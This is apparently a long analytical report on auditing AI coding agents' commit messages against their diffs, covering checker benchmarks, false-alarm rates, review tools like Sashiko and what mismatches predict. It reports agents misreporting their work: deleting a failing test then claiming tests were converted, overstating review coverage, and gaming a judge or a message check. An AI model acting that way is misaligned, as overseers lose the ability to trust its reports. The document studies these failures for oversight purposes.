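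The paper swaps the labels on this model's recall and specificity. Its recall, the share of mismatches it catches, is 79.92%, and its specificity, the share of matching commits it passes, is 89.14%. The same calculation gives a recall of 22.08% for Llama-3.1-8B and 85.08% for Kimi-K2, and the paper also labels both of these figures as specificity.

The published accuracy confirms this. If gpt-oss-20B caught 79.92% of the mismatches and passed 89.14% of the matching commits, its accuracy over all pairs would be 85.61%, exactly as published. With the labels as printed, it would be 83.45%. The published precision of 87.73% has the same problem. It is the share of the model's passes that were right, whereas about 82% of its flags were right.

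No corrected version of the paper appears to exist. These are the results for the plain prompt with the labels exchanged.

| Model | Mismatches caught | Matching commits wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 85.1% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 79.9% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.1% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.9% | 18.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 59.8% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 11.9% |
| Average | 63.8% | 14.1% |

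The average model therefore missed more than a third of the mismatches and flagged one matching commit in seven. In the paper's results, all six models were wrong on 1,272 mismatches (6.4%) but on only 235 matching commits (0.7%), which also suggests that they were worse at recognizing mismatches than matching commits.

The correction also changes which model an auditor would choose. Llama missed 78% of mismatches, although the paper describes it as flagging far too much. Kimi-K2 caught the most mismatches but had the second-highest false-alarm rate, not the lowest, as the paper claims.

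### Reasoning, examples and extra code

The corrected figures do not show that step-by-step reasoning generally makes models stricter. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it did, with fewer false alarms and more missed mismatches.

| Model | Caught: plain prompt | Caught: step by step | Wrongly flagged: plain prompt | Wrongly flagged: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 85.1% | 92.5% | 17.3% | 22.4% |
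| gpt-oss-20B | 79.9% | 77.7% | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.1% | 74.2% | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.9% | 57.2% | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 59.8% | 50.7% | 15.4% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 70.1% | 11.9% | 46.3% |

With step-by-step reasoning, Kimi-K2 and Llama flagged more commits of every kind, three models flagged fewer of every kind, and DeepSeek hardly changed. The mislabeling could mislead an auditor who wants few false alarms. That auditor would probably choose Kimi-K2 with step-by-step reasoning, which has the highest published precision in the paper (94.3%), but it would flag more than one in five matching commits.

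Worked examples had a more consistent effect. With them, every model except Llama caught fewer mismatches and raised fewer false alarms. For gpt-oss-20B, detection fell from 79.9% to 74.5% and false alarms from 10.9% to 6.4%. This may be because the only mismatch among the examples is blatant. Its message announces a new sorting algorithm, but the diff makes a text comparison case-insensitive. A model that uses this example as its standard may miss less obvious mismatches.

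One commit to Weex, a framework for building mobile apps, fits that explanation. According to the message, the commit added a parent to `renderObject`, but the code added it to `domObject`. Kimi-K2 caught the error with the plain prompt, but with the examples it treated the difference as loose terminology and passed the commit.

Kimi-K2 correctly flagged that commit, but it also wrongly questioned the message's claim that the change happened "when it is created", because the line that creates the object was just outside the diff. Including the surrounding code should prevent such mistakes. With that code, every model except Llama raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer mismatches.

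### False reasons and missing changes

The models were worst at catching false purposes. With the plain prompt, they caught 47% of false purposes on average, and the category was the weakest for five of the six models.

A commit to Apache Doris, a database, shows why. The original developer had removed a single debugging line because it was causing a bug. The line could make a function report zero bytes. The altered message said that the commit improved the accuracy of the byte count "for improved monitoring". gpt-oss-20B accepted this explanation with all four versions of the prompt. With step-by-step reasoning, it also argued for the false reason, saying that the debugging line could distort the count, so removing it would make monitoring more accurate.

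It seems harsh to count this as a failure of the models, as Zhang and colleagues do, because nothing in the diff contradicts the false reason. A human reviewer with only the diff might well accept it too. The right verdict was "cannot tell", which the prompt did not allow. At least some of the missed purposes are probably of this kind, and even a better model would not catch them without the issue or the discussion that led to the change.

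The benchmark provides little evidence about omissions, because only 176 of its 19,967 altered messages (0.9%) leave out a change, compared with 22% of the faulty agent descriptions that Gong and colleagues classified. The benchmark probably has so few because Claude could create an omission only from a message that mentioned at least two changes, and the average message is just 85 characters long.

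gpt-oss-20B caught 81% of these omissions, but each one was a change that the human author had thought worth mentioning. Real omissions include changes that nobody mentioned, such as the shorter timeout in the reminder program, and those are likely to be harder to spot.

The results are more encouraging for phantom changes, the most common fault in agents' descriptions. Kimi-K2 and gpt-oss-20B each caught about 95% of them, but Mistral caught 45% and Llama 17%.

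### One model wrote and checked the test

Claude Sonnet 4 chose the alterations, wrote the false messages, and decided which pairs to keep. In the hand check of 700 altered messages, 694 were correctly labeled, so the main concern is that the test may be too easy. Claude kept an altered message only if it could recognize the message as false, and it discarded 60% of them. Many of the discarded messages were probably still accurate, but others may have been false in ways too subtle for Claude to notice. The benchmark excludes any such messages, so its detection rates are probably too high.

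Its false-alarm rates are probably too low because the screening also dropped true messages that draw on knowledge from outside the diff. A checker is especially likely to flag such messages by mistake. If most of the dropped messages were true and gpt-oss-20B would have flagged 30% of them, its false-alarm rate on ordinary human commits would be about 18% instead of 11%.

Using models from competing companies is one safeguard. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, classified a developer's instructions to a coding agent with both Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to see whether the results depended on the choice of model. The two models agreed with a kappa of 0.81 on instructions that were not used to write the labeling rules. A person who independently labeled 55 items agreed with each model at a kappa of about 0.71. The same design would suit a benchmark of commit messages,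 with one company's model writing the false messages, another's screening them, and people labeling a sample of the pairs that either model rejects.

The benchmark's commit messages are also shorter than those agents write. They average perhaps 14 words, while the median message from Claude Code has 65. A longer message gives a checker more claims to test and more chances to raise a false alarm.

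### Results with newer models

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. No study from 2026 appears to have tested a leading model on commit messages and diffs, but two have tested newer models on similar tasks.

*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could check AI-written code review comments against diffs at the software company Atlassian. Human annotators found that 32 of 143 comments made claims the diff did not support. Google's Gemini 3 reached an F1 score of 0.82 when asked directly and 0.85 when it had to argue both sides before deciding. GPT-5.1 scored 0.75 and 0.76. These scores seem to be averages over supported and unsupported comments, so they don't show what share of the unsupported comments each model caught.

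As in the corrected benchmark, worked examples did not help the models catch more, and GPT-5.1's average recall fell from 0.74 to 0.64 with five examples. The direct question cost $0.009 per comment with Gemini 3 and $0.004 with GPT-5.1. At those prices, checking 10,000 commits of similar size would cost $40 to $90, so almost all of an audit's cost is paying for people's time.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest results. Its checker, FaithDetector, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare an agent's report on its work with the record of the session. It splits the report into claims, looks for evidence on each, and uses a list of common faults the researchers compiled from earlier cases. They tested it on 2,356 hand-labeled claims from 409 reports.

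| Method, both with GPT-6 Astra | False or unsupported claims caught | Sound claims wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 2.2% | 90.9% |
| One plain question | 59.7% | 4.2% | 78.8% |

With the same model and records, the more structured method caught far more and raised fewer false alarms. The experiment does not show which part of the method caused the improvement. Still, an auditor who asks a strong model a one-line question may not get the best results from it.

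Some of these catches would also apply to commit messages. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, and the plain question did not. FaithDetector was also sometimes too strict. One claim was that an installation command had created a file, which the command normally does. FaithDetector flagged this claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

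An auditor of commit messages shouldn't expect a precision of 91%, because precision depends on the share of claims that are false or unsupported. The published figures imply that this share was about one in five in the test. If it were only 1.7%, the same checker would have a precision of 40%.

The second reason is that false alarms add up over a long message. If each accurate claim has a 2.2% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a message with 14 accurate claims has a 27% chance of getting at least one false flag. Errors within a message are probably related, which would lower that figure. Still, before using a published false-alarm rate to plan the work, an auditor should find out whether it is per claim or per message.

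### The load from 10,000 commits

Suppose an auditor runs gpt-oss-20B with the plain prompt on 10,000 commits, and 1.7% of them are mismatches, the rate at which Gong and colleagues' score flagged agents' pull requests. The model catches 136 of the 170 mismatches (79.92%). It also flags 1,068 of the 9,830 matching commits (10.86%), so only 11% of its 1,204 flags are right.

| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Missed mismatches | Precision |
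|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 136 | 1,068 | 34 | 11% |
| 4.6% | 368 | 1,036 | 92 | 26% |
| 10% | 799 | 977 | 201 | 45% |

The middle row uses the rough correction of Gong and colleagues' rate worked out earlier. The number of false flags hardly changes between rows because nearly all the commits match in every case. With the paper's labels as printed, the first row would have had 152 true flags and 1,974 false ones. The model would then look better at catching mismatches, but its flags would take much more work to review.

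If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, 1,204 flags take 100 hours, or about 44 minutes for each mismatch found. That is still far better than reading commits at random, which would mean reading about 59 for each mismatch. But reviewers who see eight or nine false flags in a row may stop reading flags carefully. If the false-alarm rate is really 18%, precision at the lowest base rate falls to 7%.

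### Checkers already in use

Linux kernel developers have been arguing about this problem since Gushchin (2026) told them in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* that his team's AI reviewer was available as a service. Sashiko examines proposed kernel changes in several stages. The second stage checks whether the code matches the claims in the commit message and looks for missing pieces and undocumented side effects.

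The Linux kernel receives thousands of proposed changes a week, and a shortage of reviewers is already its main bottleneck, according to *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026). At gpt-oss-20B's false-alarm rate, a check would wrongly flag about 109 of every thousand accurate messages. Sashiko uses stronger models and may do much better, but there don't seem to be any published error rates for its message check alone.

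The developers dispute the error rate of Sashiko's reviews as a whole. bexelbie (2026), in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, reports that the maintainer Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko mandatory for memory management code and cited a hit rate of about 60% on real bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes, another maintainer, objected that this was the rate per review, not per comment. The rate per comment could be much lower. If every review had five comments, and 60% of reviews had exactly one correct comment and the rest had none, only 12% of the comments would be correct. Someone replying in the same mailing-list discussion asked for fewer false positives before Sashiko started emailing its reviews to the memory management developers.

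Smaller tools also run this check. Abaakouk, writing for the software company Mergify, describes AI checks that each enforce a single rule, including one that pull request titles and descriptions should match the diff.

Other tools for reviewing commit messages concentrate on form. Gerrit, a code review system, has an AI reviewer for commit messages whose instructions include checking "accuracy". But the rules in Gerrit's *Git Commit Message & Metadata Standards* cover title length, line breaks, context, tone and the reference lines at the end, and none explains how to compare the message with the diff. If a project already reviews its commit messages with AI, an auditor should ask to see the prompt and check whether it covers that comparison.

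### Reducing the number of flags

Simple rules can do some of the model's work. A script can compare the file names in a message with the diff and catch almost all wrong ones, whereas gpt-oss-20B missed about one in ten. A rule can also set aside commits that are unlikely to matter, such as those changing only comments or whitespace. Suppose these make up 40% of the commits but contain only 10% of the mismatches (both figures are invented). The model would then check 6,000 commits containing 153 mismatches.

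A stricter option is to review a commit only if the model and a rule-based score both flag it. The last row below combines gpt-oss-20B with Gong and colleagues' weighted score, using that score's published error rates and assuming their errors are independent. All rows are calculated for 10,000 commits and a base rate of 1.7%.

| Setup | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 136 | 1,068 | 11% |
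| Model with worked examples | 127 | 631 | 17% |
| Model after the first pass | 122 | 635 | 16% |
| First pass and worked examples | 114 | 375 | 23% |
| Model and weighted score both flag | 74 | 15 | 83% |

Requiring both checkers to flag a commit nearly eliminates false flags, but it misses 96 of the 170 mismatches. If the weighted score's detection rate is nearer 28%, as estimated earlier, only 38 correct flags remain. The two checkers probably also miss some of the same mismatches, particularly omissions in long messages. This setup suits a team that has time to review only a few flags, but it would be a poor way to look for deliberate concealment.

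Worked examples offer the best trade-off in the table, removing 437 false flags while losing nine true ones. Project-specific rules can also help. *Learning From Developers* (2026), which studied ten years of reviews in the kernel's memory subsystem, combined rules with a language model to check proposed changes and reports a false-positive rate 1.6 times lower. The same reduction here would leave 667 false flags. However, that system looks for faults in the code, so its benefit for checking messages is a guess.

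Sampling helps when the auditor wants to know how common mismatches are and doesn't need to find every one. Reviewing 200 of the 1,204 flags takes about 17 hours. If 23 of those 200 are correct, the full set contains an estimated 138 correct flags, with a 95% interval from 94 to 201. The auditor still has to check some of the commits the model passed to estimate how many mismatches it missed.

The last method is to use the project's own commits to set a threshold for flagging, which requires a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues had their models rate each comment from 0 (fully supported) to 4 (completely unsupported). An auditor using the same scale could flag only messages rated 3 or above. Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step prompt asked for a confidence level, but the output format had no field for it.

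With a detection rate of 79.9% and a base rate of 1.7%, the false-alarm rate must be about 1.4% for half of the flags to be correct. That is roughly an eighth of gpt-oss-20B's rate. A stricter threshold will usually lower detection too, so the false-alarm rate would have to be below 1.4%.

The hand-labeled baseline sample is useful for choosing a threshold but too small to confirm it. If the checker wrongly flags six of 427 matching commits, the measured false-alarm rate is 1.4%, but the true rate could be between 0.6% and 3.0%. If 1.7% of all commits have messages that don't match their diffs, that range puts precision between 31% and 68%. A quicker approach is to measure precision directly by running the checker on about 3,000 new commits and reviewing only those it flags. If 41 of 82 flags are correct, the range for precision narrows to 39–61%, and the review takes about seven hours.

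## Acting on a flag: what a mismatch predicts about the change

A reviewer who confirms a flag knows the message is wrong but still has to decide what to do about the code, which may be sound. How suspicious the reviewer should be depends on whether changes with mismatched messages turn out worse than others. Most of the evidence is on the related question of whether projects accept such changes.

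### Acceptance and time to merge

Gong and colleagues compared the 406 agent pull requests that their weighted score flagged with the 22,841 that it passed. Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Among accepted pull requests, the flagged ones took a mean of 55.8 hours to merge and the others took 16.0 hours.

The researchers classify both effects as small, despite the gap of 52 percentage points. For acceptance, they used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and got 0.166. The value is low because flags are rare. Projects rejected most flagged pull requests, but these made up only 291 of the 4,850 rejections (6%).

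The difference in merge time depends heavily on a few slow cases. The paper's breakdowns by agent and by task cover 112 of the 115 flagged pull requests that projects merged, and those 112 took a mean of 34 hours. For the overall mean to be 55.8 hours, the other three must have averaged about 36 days. For unflagged pull requests, the mean from the breakdowns is 13 hours, compared with 16 overall. Flagged pull requests therefore took about 21 hours longer than unflagged ones in the breakdowns, compared with 40 hours longer overall.

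The 40 hours that Gong and colleagues describe as wasted are elapsed time, not hours of work. On average, flagged pull requests received fewer reviews than the others (0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64).

In regression models that controlled for the agent, the type of task, and the numbers of lines and files changed, flagged pull requests were still less likely to be accepted and slower to merge (p < 0.001 for both). The gap therefore isn't simply due to flagged pull requests coming from agents that projects reject more often anyway. But when a regression estimates one average effect, a single agent can still account for most of it.

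### The gap without Copilot

| Agent | Flagged pull requests | Accepted, flagged | Accepted, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| All | 406 | 28.3% | 80.0% |
| All except Copilot | 172 | 62.2% | 82.5% |

Projects accepted only eight of Copilot's 234 flagged pull requests. The last row, recalculated from the published counts, excludes Copilot. Without Copilot, the gap shrinks from 52 points to 20, and most of the remaining gap comes from Codex, the only other agent with a statistically significant difference. Devin and Claude Code had too few flagged pull requests to support any conclusion.

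With Copilot included, flags were 9.6 times as common among rejected pull requests as among accepted ones. Without Copilot, they were 2.8 times as common, so a flag raised the chance of rejection from about 18% to 38%. A project that uses another agent should expect a ratio closer to 2.8.

The difference in merge time between flagged and unflagged pull requests also varies by agent. Codex's flagged pull requests took a mean of 38.6 hours to merge, compared with 5.7 hours for its unflagged ones. For Copilot, Devin and Claude Code, flagged pull requests merged sooner on average than unflagged ones, but none of these three agents had more than eight flagged pull requests.

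### Work that never arrived

Poor descriptions alone are unlikely to explain an acceptance rate as low as 3.4%. Many of these pull requests may be plans that Copilot posted for work it never finished, which would leave reviewers little or nothing to merge.

Unfinished work would fit the large share of phantom changes among Copilot's mismatches, but it probably isn't the only cause. If projects accepted Copilot's finished pull requests at the usual 59.4% whether or not they had a flag, about 220 of the 234 flagged ones would have to be unfinished. Gong and colleagues have published their data, so somebody could count the empty diffs among the 234 and repeat the comparison without them.

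The regression's control for size does not fix this problem and may make it worse. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that unmerged agent pull requests tend to be larger. A model that assumes a steady relationship between size and acceptance would therefore predict an unusually high chance of acceptance for an empty pull request. When a project rejects it, the model counts the rejection as an effect of the flag.

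A flag that finds missing work is useful, but it is not evidence of deception, because an outdated plan and a deliberately false claim can leave the same text beside the same diff. To tell them apart, an auditor has to know what the agent had done when it last edited the description.

The wording of an agent's report helps a little in judging whether the report is accurate. *AgentSWE* checked agent reports against the record and found nine that the record contradicted, all of which claimed that the work was complete. It found no contradictions in the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. A pull request marked "[WIP]" therefore deserves less suspicion than one described as a finished fix, and an auditor should count the two separately.

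### Studies of message quality

There is more research on whether good messages predict good outcomes. Most of these studies measure whether a message describes both what changed and why, not whether the description is true.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* found that better commit messages were less likely to come from accepted pull requests. Across 675 security-related pull requests by agents, 45.6% of the messages with both elements came from accepted pull requests, compared with 58.0% of the other messages. The percentages count commit messages, so a pull request with 20 commits counts 20 times.

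Much of the difference comes from which agents wrote the messages. Codex wrote 19% of the weaker messages but only 4% of the better ones, and projects accepted nearly all its work. Giving both groups the same mix of agents cuts the gap from 12 points to 6. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from Devin, whose figures are 36.9% and 54.0%. For Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor combined, they are 47.9% and 49.8%. Devin's result may also have little to do with its messages, since projects closed 31.6% of its rejected pull requests for inactivity.

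*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* also found no strong link between message quality and acceptance. Averaged over task types, Codex had the lowest share of good messages (32%) and the highest acceptance rate (83%), while Claude Code had 68% good messages and a 66% acceptance rate. The five agents compared differ in many ways besides their messages, so this is weak evidence for or against a link.

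Some evidence links commit messages to defects in human commits. Li and Ahmed (2023), in *Commit Message Matters*, concluded that message quality affects how prone software is to defects. The security study summarizes their result as a higher chance of defects when the message omits the reason for the change. But a developer in a hurry may write both worse code and worse messages, in which case fixing the message would not prevent the defect.

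Barnett, Gathuru and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Commit Message Detail and Defect Proneness in Java Projects*, built models to predict which commits would introduce defects in 342 GitHub repositories. Adding the length and content of the message significantly improved the models' explanatory power in 43% to 80% of the projects. *On the Use of Commit Messages for Corrective Software Maintenance* reports similar gains in other studies. But message length can improve a model whether longer messages go with fewer defects or more. They might go with more, because complicated changes need more explanation.

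Santos and Hindle (2016), in *Judging a Commit by Its Cover*, tested whether unusual commit messages accompany bad code. For each project, they trained a simple language model on the commit messages of all the other projects in their data, then measured how unlikely each of the project's own messages was under that model. They judged code quality by whether the commit built and passed its tests on an automated service. Their data covered 120,822 commits, or 108,989 after they removed more automatic and non-English messages.

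Commits with unusual messages failed slightly more often. The 99% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.007 to 0.468, which is far too wide for 108,989 separate observations. The researchers presumably correlated averages for groups of commits, and such correlations tend to look stronger than those for individual commits. They concluded that the result had no practical use for developers. One commit with the message "I'm sloppy" passed, while one with the message "added init.d test to travis config" failed.

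A false commit message can be detailed, give a reason for the change and sound ordinary. The methods in these studies would not have detected such a message, so an auditor can't use the results to judge how worrying a mismatch is.

### Why acceptance is a poor measure of harm

Projects reject pull requests for many reasons unrelated to the code. In the security study, maintainers gave no explanation for 38.8% of the 219 rejections, and another 12.3% followed a period of inactivity. Maintainers cited new bugs or broken interfaces in only 10.5%. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes earlier work on agent pull requests in general, in which most rejections came from abandoned reviews, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. For bug fixes, *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) lists failing tests and incomplete fixes, but also workflow and timing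 problems.

Acceptance is not strong evidence of quality either. The task-level study found that 90.6% of agent pull requests, and 98.2% of Codex's, had no review comments. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully without commenting, but we can't tell how many from the data.

The security study allows a more direct check. It ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, before and after each change. Its figures for the five agents add up to 51 of 354 accepted pull requests with at least one new alert (14.4%) and 29 of 219 rejected ones (13.2%). Semgrep alerts are not confirmed vulnerabilities, but if acceptance tracked security at all closely, a clearly larger share of the rejected pull requests should have introduced them.

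Measuring acceptance also misses the cases that matter most, because it counts a harmful change that gets through review as a success. Rejected code never reaches users, so a mismatch harms them only if the change is accepted, as the event-stream backdoor was.

### What happens after merging

Reverts, which undo changes a project has already merged, are a closer measure of harm. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests from AIDev for 90 days. The table lists its revert rates beside the flag rates from Gong and colleagues.

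| Author | Pull requests flagged | Reverted within 90 days of merging |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 4.5% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 0.9% | 10.5% |
| Codex | 0.8% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| People | Not measured | 11.5% |

Devin had the lowest flag rate and the highest revert rate. Copilot had by far the highest flag rate, but its revert rate was statistically indistinguishable from people's. An agent's flag rate is therefore a bad guide to how often projects will undo its work. This comparison between agents does not show whether flagged pull requests fare worse than unflagged ones from the same agent.

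The revert rates are also approximate. Kraishan searched for commits that touched the pull request's most-changed file and had messages that looked like reverts. That search may count reverts of other changes to the same file, and it misses cases where developers rewrite the code without calling it a revert.

Other measures of what happens to agents' code give different results. In *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026) counted agent pull requests containing at least one reverting commit. Copilot had the highest share, at 7.6%, and Codex the lowest, at 0.7%. Pham and Ghaleb found that functions and classes added by agents disappeared after a median of 3 days, compared with 34 for those added by people. But *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a study in which agents' code disappeared at about the same rate as people's, though it needed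 corrective maintenance about 1.5 times as often.

No published study appears to have linked mismatches in agents' commits to later reverts, defects or vulnerabilities. The nearest evidence comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which tested agents on reviews that required them to read a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Agents were more likely to miss planted defects in runs where they overstated their coverage than in runs where they touched every file. That comparison doesn't separate the false report's link to missed defects from that of the skipped reading, because an agent that admitted skipping a file could have missed the same defects.

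The missing study would be fairly easy to start by matching Gong and colleagues' pull requests with Kraishan's, since both sets came from AIDev's more popular repositories. But projects merged only 115 of the flagged pull requests, and each agent's usual revert rate implies about nine reverts among them. If a mismatch doubled the risk of a revert, the comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting it. It would probably miss a smaller effect.

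An auditor can repeat the comparison on local commits, with a better outcome measure, to test whether mismatches predict serious faults. The auditor could select 200 commits with confirmed mismatches and 200 matching ones, from the same agent and of similar size. Reviewers would see the task and the diff, but not the message or the commit's group. If they found serious faults in 20 of the mismatched commits and 10 of the others, the risk ratio would be 2, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 4.2, so chance could still explain the difference. With 400 commits in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from 1.2 to 3.4. For a measure that takes less work, the auditor could follow *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) and scan the code before and after each merge with SonarQube, which reports probable bugs and vulnerabilities.

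### What to do with four common flags

Until such results exist, a confirmed mismatch justifies a closer look at the change but not automatic rejection. False claims are too common in agents' work to treat each one as misconduct. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 agent work reports, sometimes alongside genuine edits and passing tests.

Following up on a flag also takes longer than the five minutes assumed earlier for deciding whether it is right. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out a challenged claim took a mean of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time.

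At low base rates most flags are false, so the reviewer should first reread the whole message against the whole diff. The reviewer should then check whether the change has already reached users, because a merged change is more urgent than a proposed one. The next step depends on the kind of mismatch.

When a diff is empty, the reviewer should first confirm that it really is, since Git's standard commands often show no changes for a merge commit. A rebase may also have dropped the change. If neither applies, the reviewer can look for work that the agent saved but never committed. There is no new code to review, so the main danger is that people believe a problem is fixed when it isn't. The reviewer should therefore reopen any issue that the commit closed, and either send the task back to the agent or close the pull request. If one agent keeps submitting empty pull requests, a rule that blocks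 them will save more time than reviewing them.

When the message describes a test that the diff doesn't contain, the reviewer should search for it under another name and in neighboring commits. If the test doesn't exist, the reviewer should treat the code as untested, even if the message includes a claim that tests pass. For the reminder program, someone should write a test that calls `send_reminder()` for a user with no email address, and check that it fails on the old code and passes on the exact version in the commit. If it does and the rest of the change is sound, the reviewer should correct the message and accept the commit.

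How closely to review a file the message doesn't mention depends first on what the file does. Automatically generated files and formatting changes need only a note. A file that controls dependencies, permissions, passwords, network access or the build process needs a full review by someone who knows that part of the program, even if only one line changed. For a new dependency, the reviewer should find out who publishes it and why the task needs it. If nobody can explain the change, the reviewer should take it out of the pull request, or revert it if it is already merged.

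Unrequested changes deserve this attention even when they look harmless. In the 500 reverting commits that Oukay and colleagues examined by hand, the most common reasons were unintended side effects and overengineering (22.3%), and another 12.5% involved dependencies. They did not record whether the original messages mentioned those changes. Asking the agent to commit unrelated work separately makes that work easier to review and undo.

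When the purpose of a change is disputed, the reviewer should read the issue and the instructions the agent received, and ask the person who assigned the task. Asking the agent can turn up leads, but its answer is another claim to check. Some purposes can be tested, such as a claim that a change makes reminders faster, which the reviewer can check by timing the program before and after. If the records don't give the purpose and no test applies, the reviewer should mark the purpose "cannot tell", remove the unsupported reason from the message, and judge the code on what it does.

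## Acting on a pass: what agreement leaves unchecked and which records can check it

A checker passes most of the commits it reads. In the earlier example of 10,000 commits with a base rate of 1.7%, gpt-oss-20B would pass 8,796, and only 34 of those would have messages that don't match their diffs. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the message is accurate, but much weaker evidence that anybody wanted the change or that the change is safe.

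### Agreement by construction

The main objection to relying on a pass is that an agent may write its message by summarizing its own diff. Stetsenko (2026) calls this the typical case in *Lore* but does not measure how common it is. Some tools are designed to generate the message by sending the diff to a language model. A capable model seldom gets such a summary badly wrong, so the message will nearly always agree with the diff, whatever the diff contains.

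Suppose the agent working on the reminder program also turned off encryption for the connection to the mail server. A tool that reads the diff might write "Handle missing addresses and disable mail encryption", and the commit would pass the check without the check exposing the problem. The accurate summary still has some value, because a reviewer who read it would probably object.

Even when agents don't summarize their diffs, a pass is less informative than a flag. In the earlier example, 5% of changes were bad, and finding a mismatch raised the probability that a change was bad to about 14%. A pass from a perfect checker would lower it only to 3.9%, because most of the bad changes have accurate messages. A pass from a checker that detects 80% of mismatches and wrongly flags 10% of matching commits would lower it to 4.2%. If the agent summarizes its diffs and has a 1% mismatch rate for both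 good and bad changes, a pass leaves the probability at 5%.

### Messages written from a plan or from memory

Comparing a commit message with the diff is a real test if the agent wrote the message from its plan, as Copilot sometimes seems to do, or from what it retained of a long session, rather than from the finished diff.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study of real coding sessions by the AI research organization Transluce, includes a related case in which an agent was asked to update a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. In the published transcript, the agent removed a failing test and mentioned the removal in its reasoning, then told the user "Integration Tests Converted". If the agent had put that claim in a commit message, an auditor could have caught it, because the diff would show the deleted test.

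Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, looked for drift toward the plan across thousands of sessions. For each session they compared the steps the agent planned (P), the log of its actions (L) and its final report (R). They reduced each to a sequence of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

index = C(R, P) − C(R, L).

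C(R, P) is the share of the report's sequence that also occurs in the plan, in the same order, and C(R, L) is the same share for the log. A positive index means the report resembles the plan more than the logged work. The median index over 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

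Part of that correlation follows from how the index is calculated. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report shares with the log anything it shares with the plan, and the index cannot be positive. The more planned steps the agent drops, the higher the index can go. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session would show how much correlation remains when no real drift is possible. Until somebody does this, the result is only weak evidence that agents report their plans.

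Another reply to the objection is that accurate messages speed up review, even if agreement between message and diff is almost guaranteed. This is plausible, since they can help a reviewer find the important parts of a change sooner, but no study appears to have tested it. The links with review and merge times found by Watanabe and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues are too weak to settle the question.

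### When agreement becomes a requirement

Suppose a project blocks every commit whose message fails the check. The original reminder commit fails, because its message claims a test that doesn't exist and says behaviour is unchanged for other users. The agent could write the test and restore the old timeout. It could also leave the code alone and submit a new message:

```
Skip reminders for users with no email address

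Return early from send_reminder() when the address is
missing. Remove retry(), which nothing calls. Shorten the
mail timeout from 30 to 5 seconds, because slow servers
were delaying the queue. All tests pass.
```

This message matches the diff, so the commit now passes. But the program still has no test for the crash and still times out on slow mail servers after 5 seconds. Rewriting the message also removed the best clue that the agent left something unfinished.

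If agents corrected 90% of their mismatched messages in this way, the mismatch rates in the earlier example would fall from 30% to 3% for bad changes and from 10% to 1% for good ones. A mismatch would still triple the odds that a change is bad, but the check would miss 97% of bad changes instead of 70%. An auditor can limit this loss by saving the first message an agent writes for each change and checking that version.

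Training an agent to pass the check would increase the pressure to write messages that pass, whether or not they are accurate. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. They point to Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the environments agents work in. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a language-model judge without making the predictions more accurate.

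Rewarding an agent for avoiding false claims has a different flaw, because the agent can earn the reward by claiming less. Yang and colleagues suggest testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one overly hedged. The method should give all three the same credit for the work but different scores for the reporting.

Rewarding admissions of failure may not be enough either. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that OpenAI used that approach to reduce false claims by its o3 model. Three later OpenAI models, all versions of GPT-5.6, still gave misleading accounts of 93.6% of the file reviews they left incomplete. The training may have had some effect, but nobody knows how those models would have behaved without it.

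### Asking agents for more than a summary

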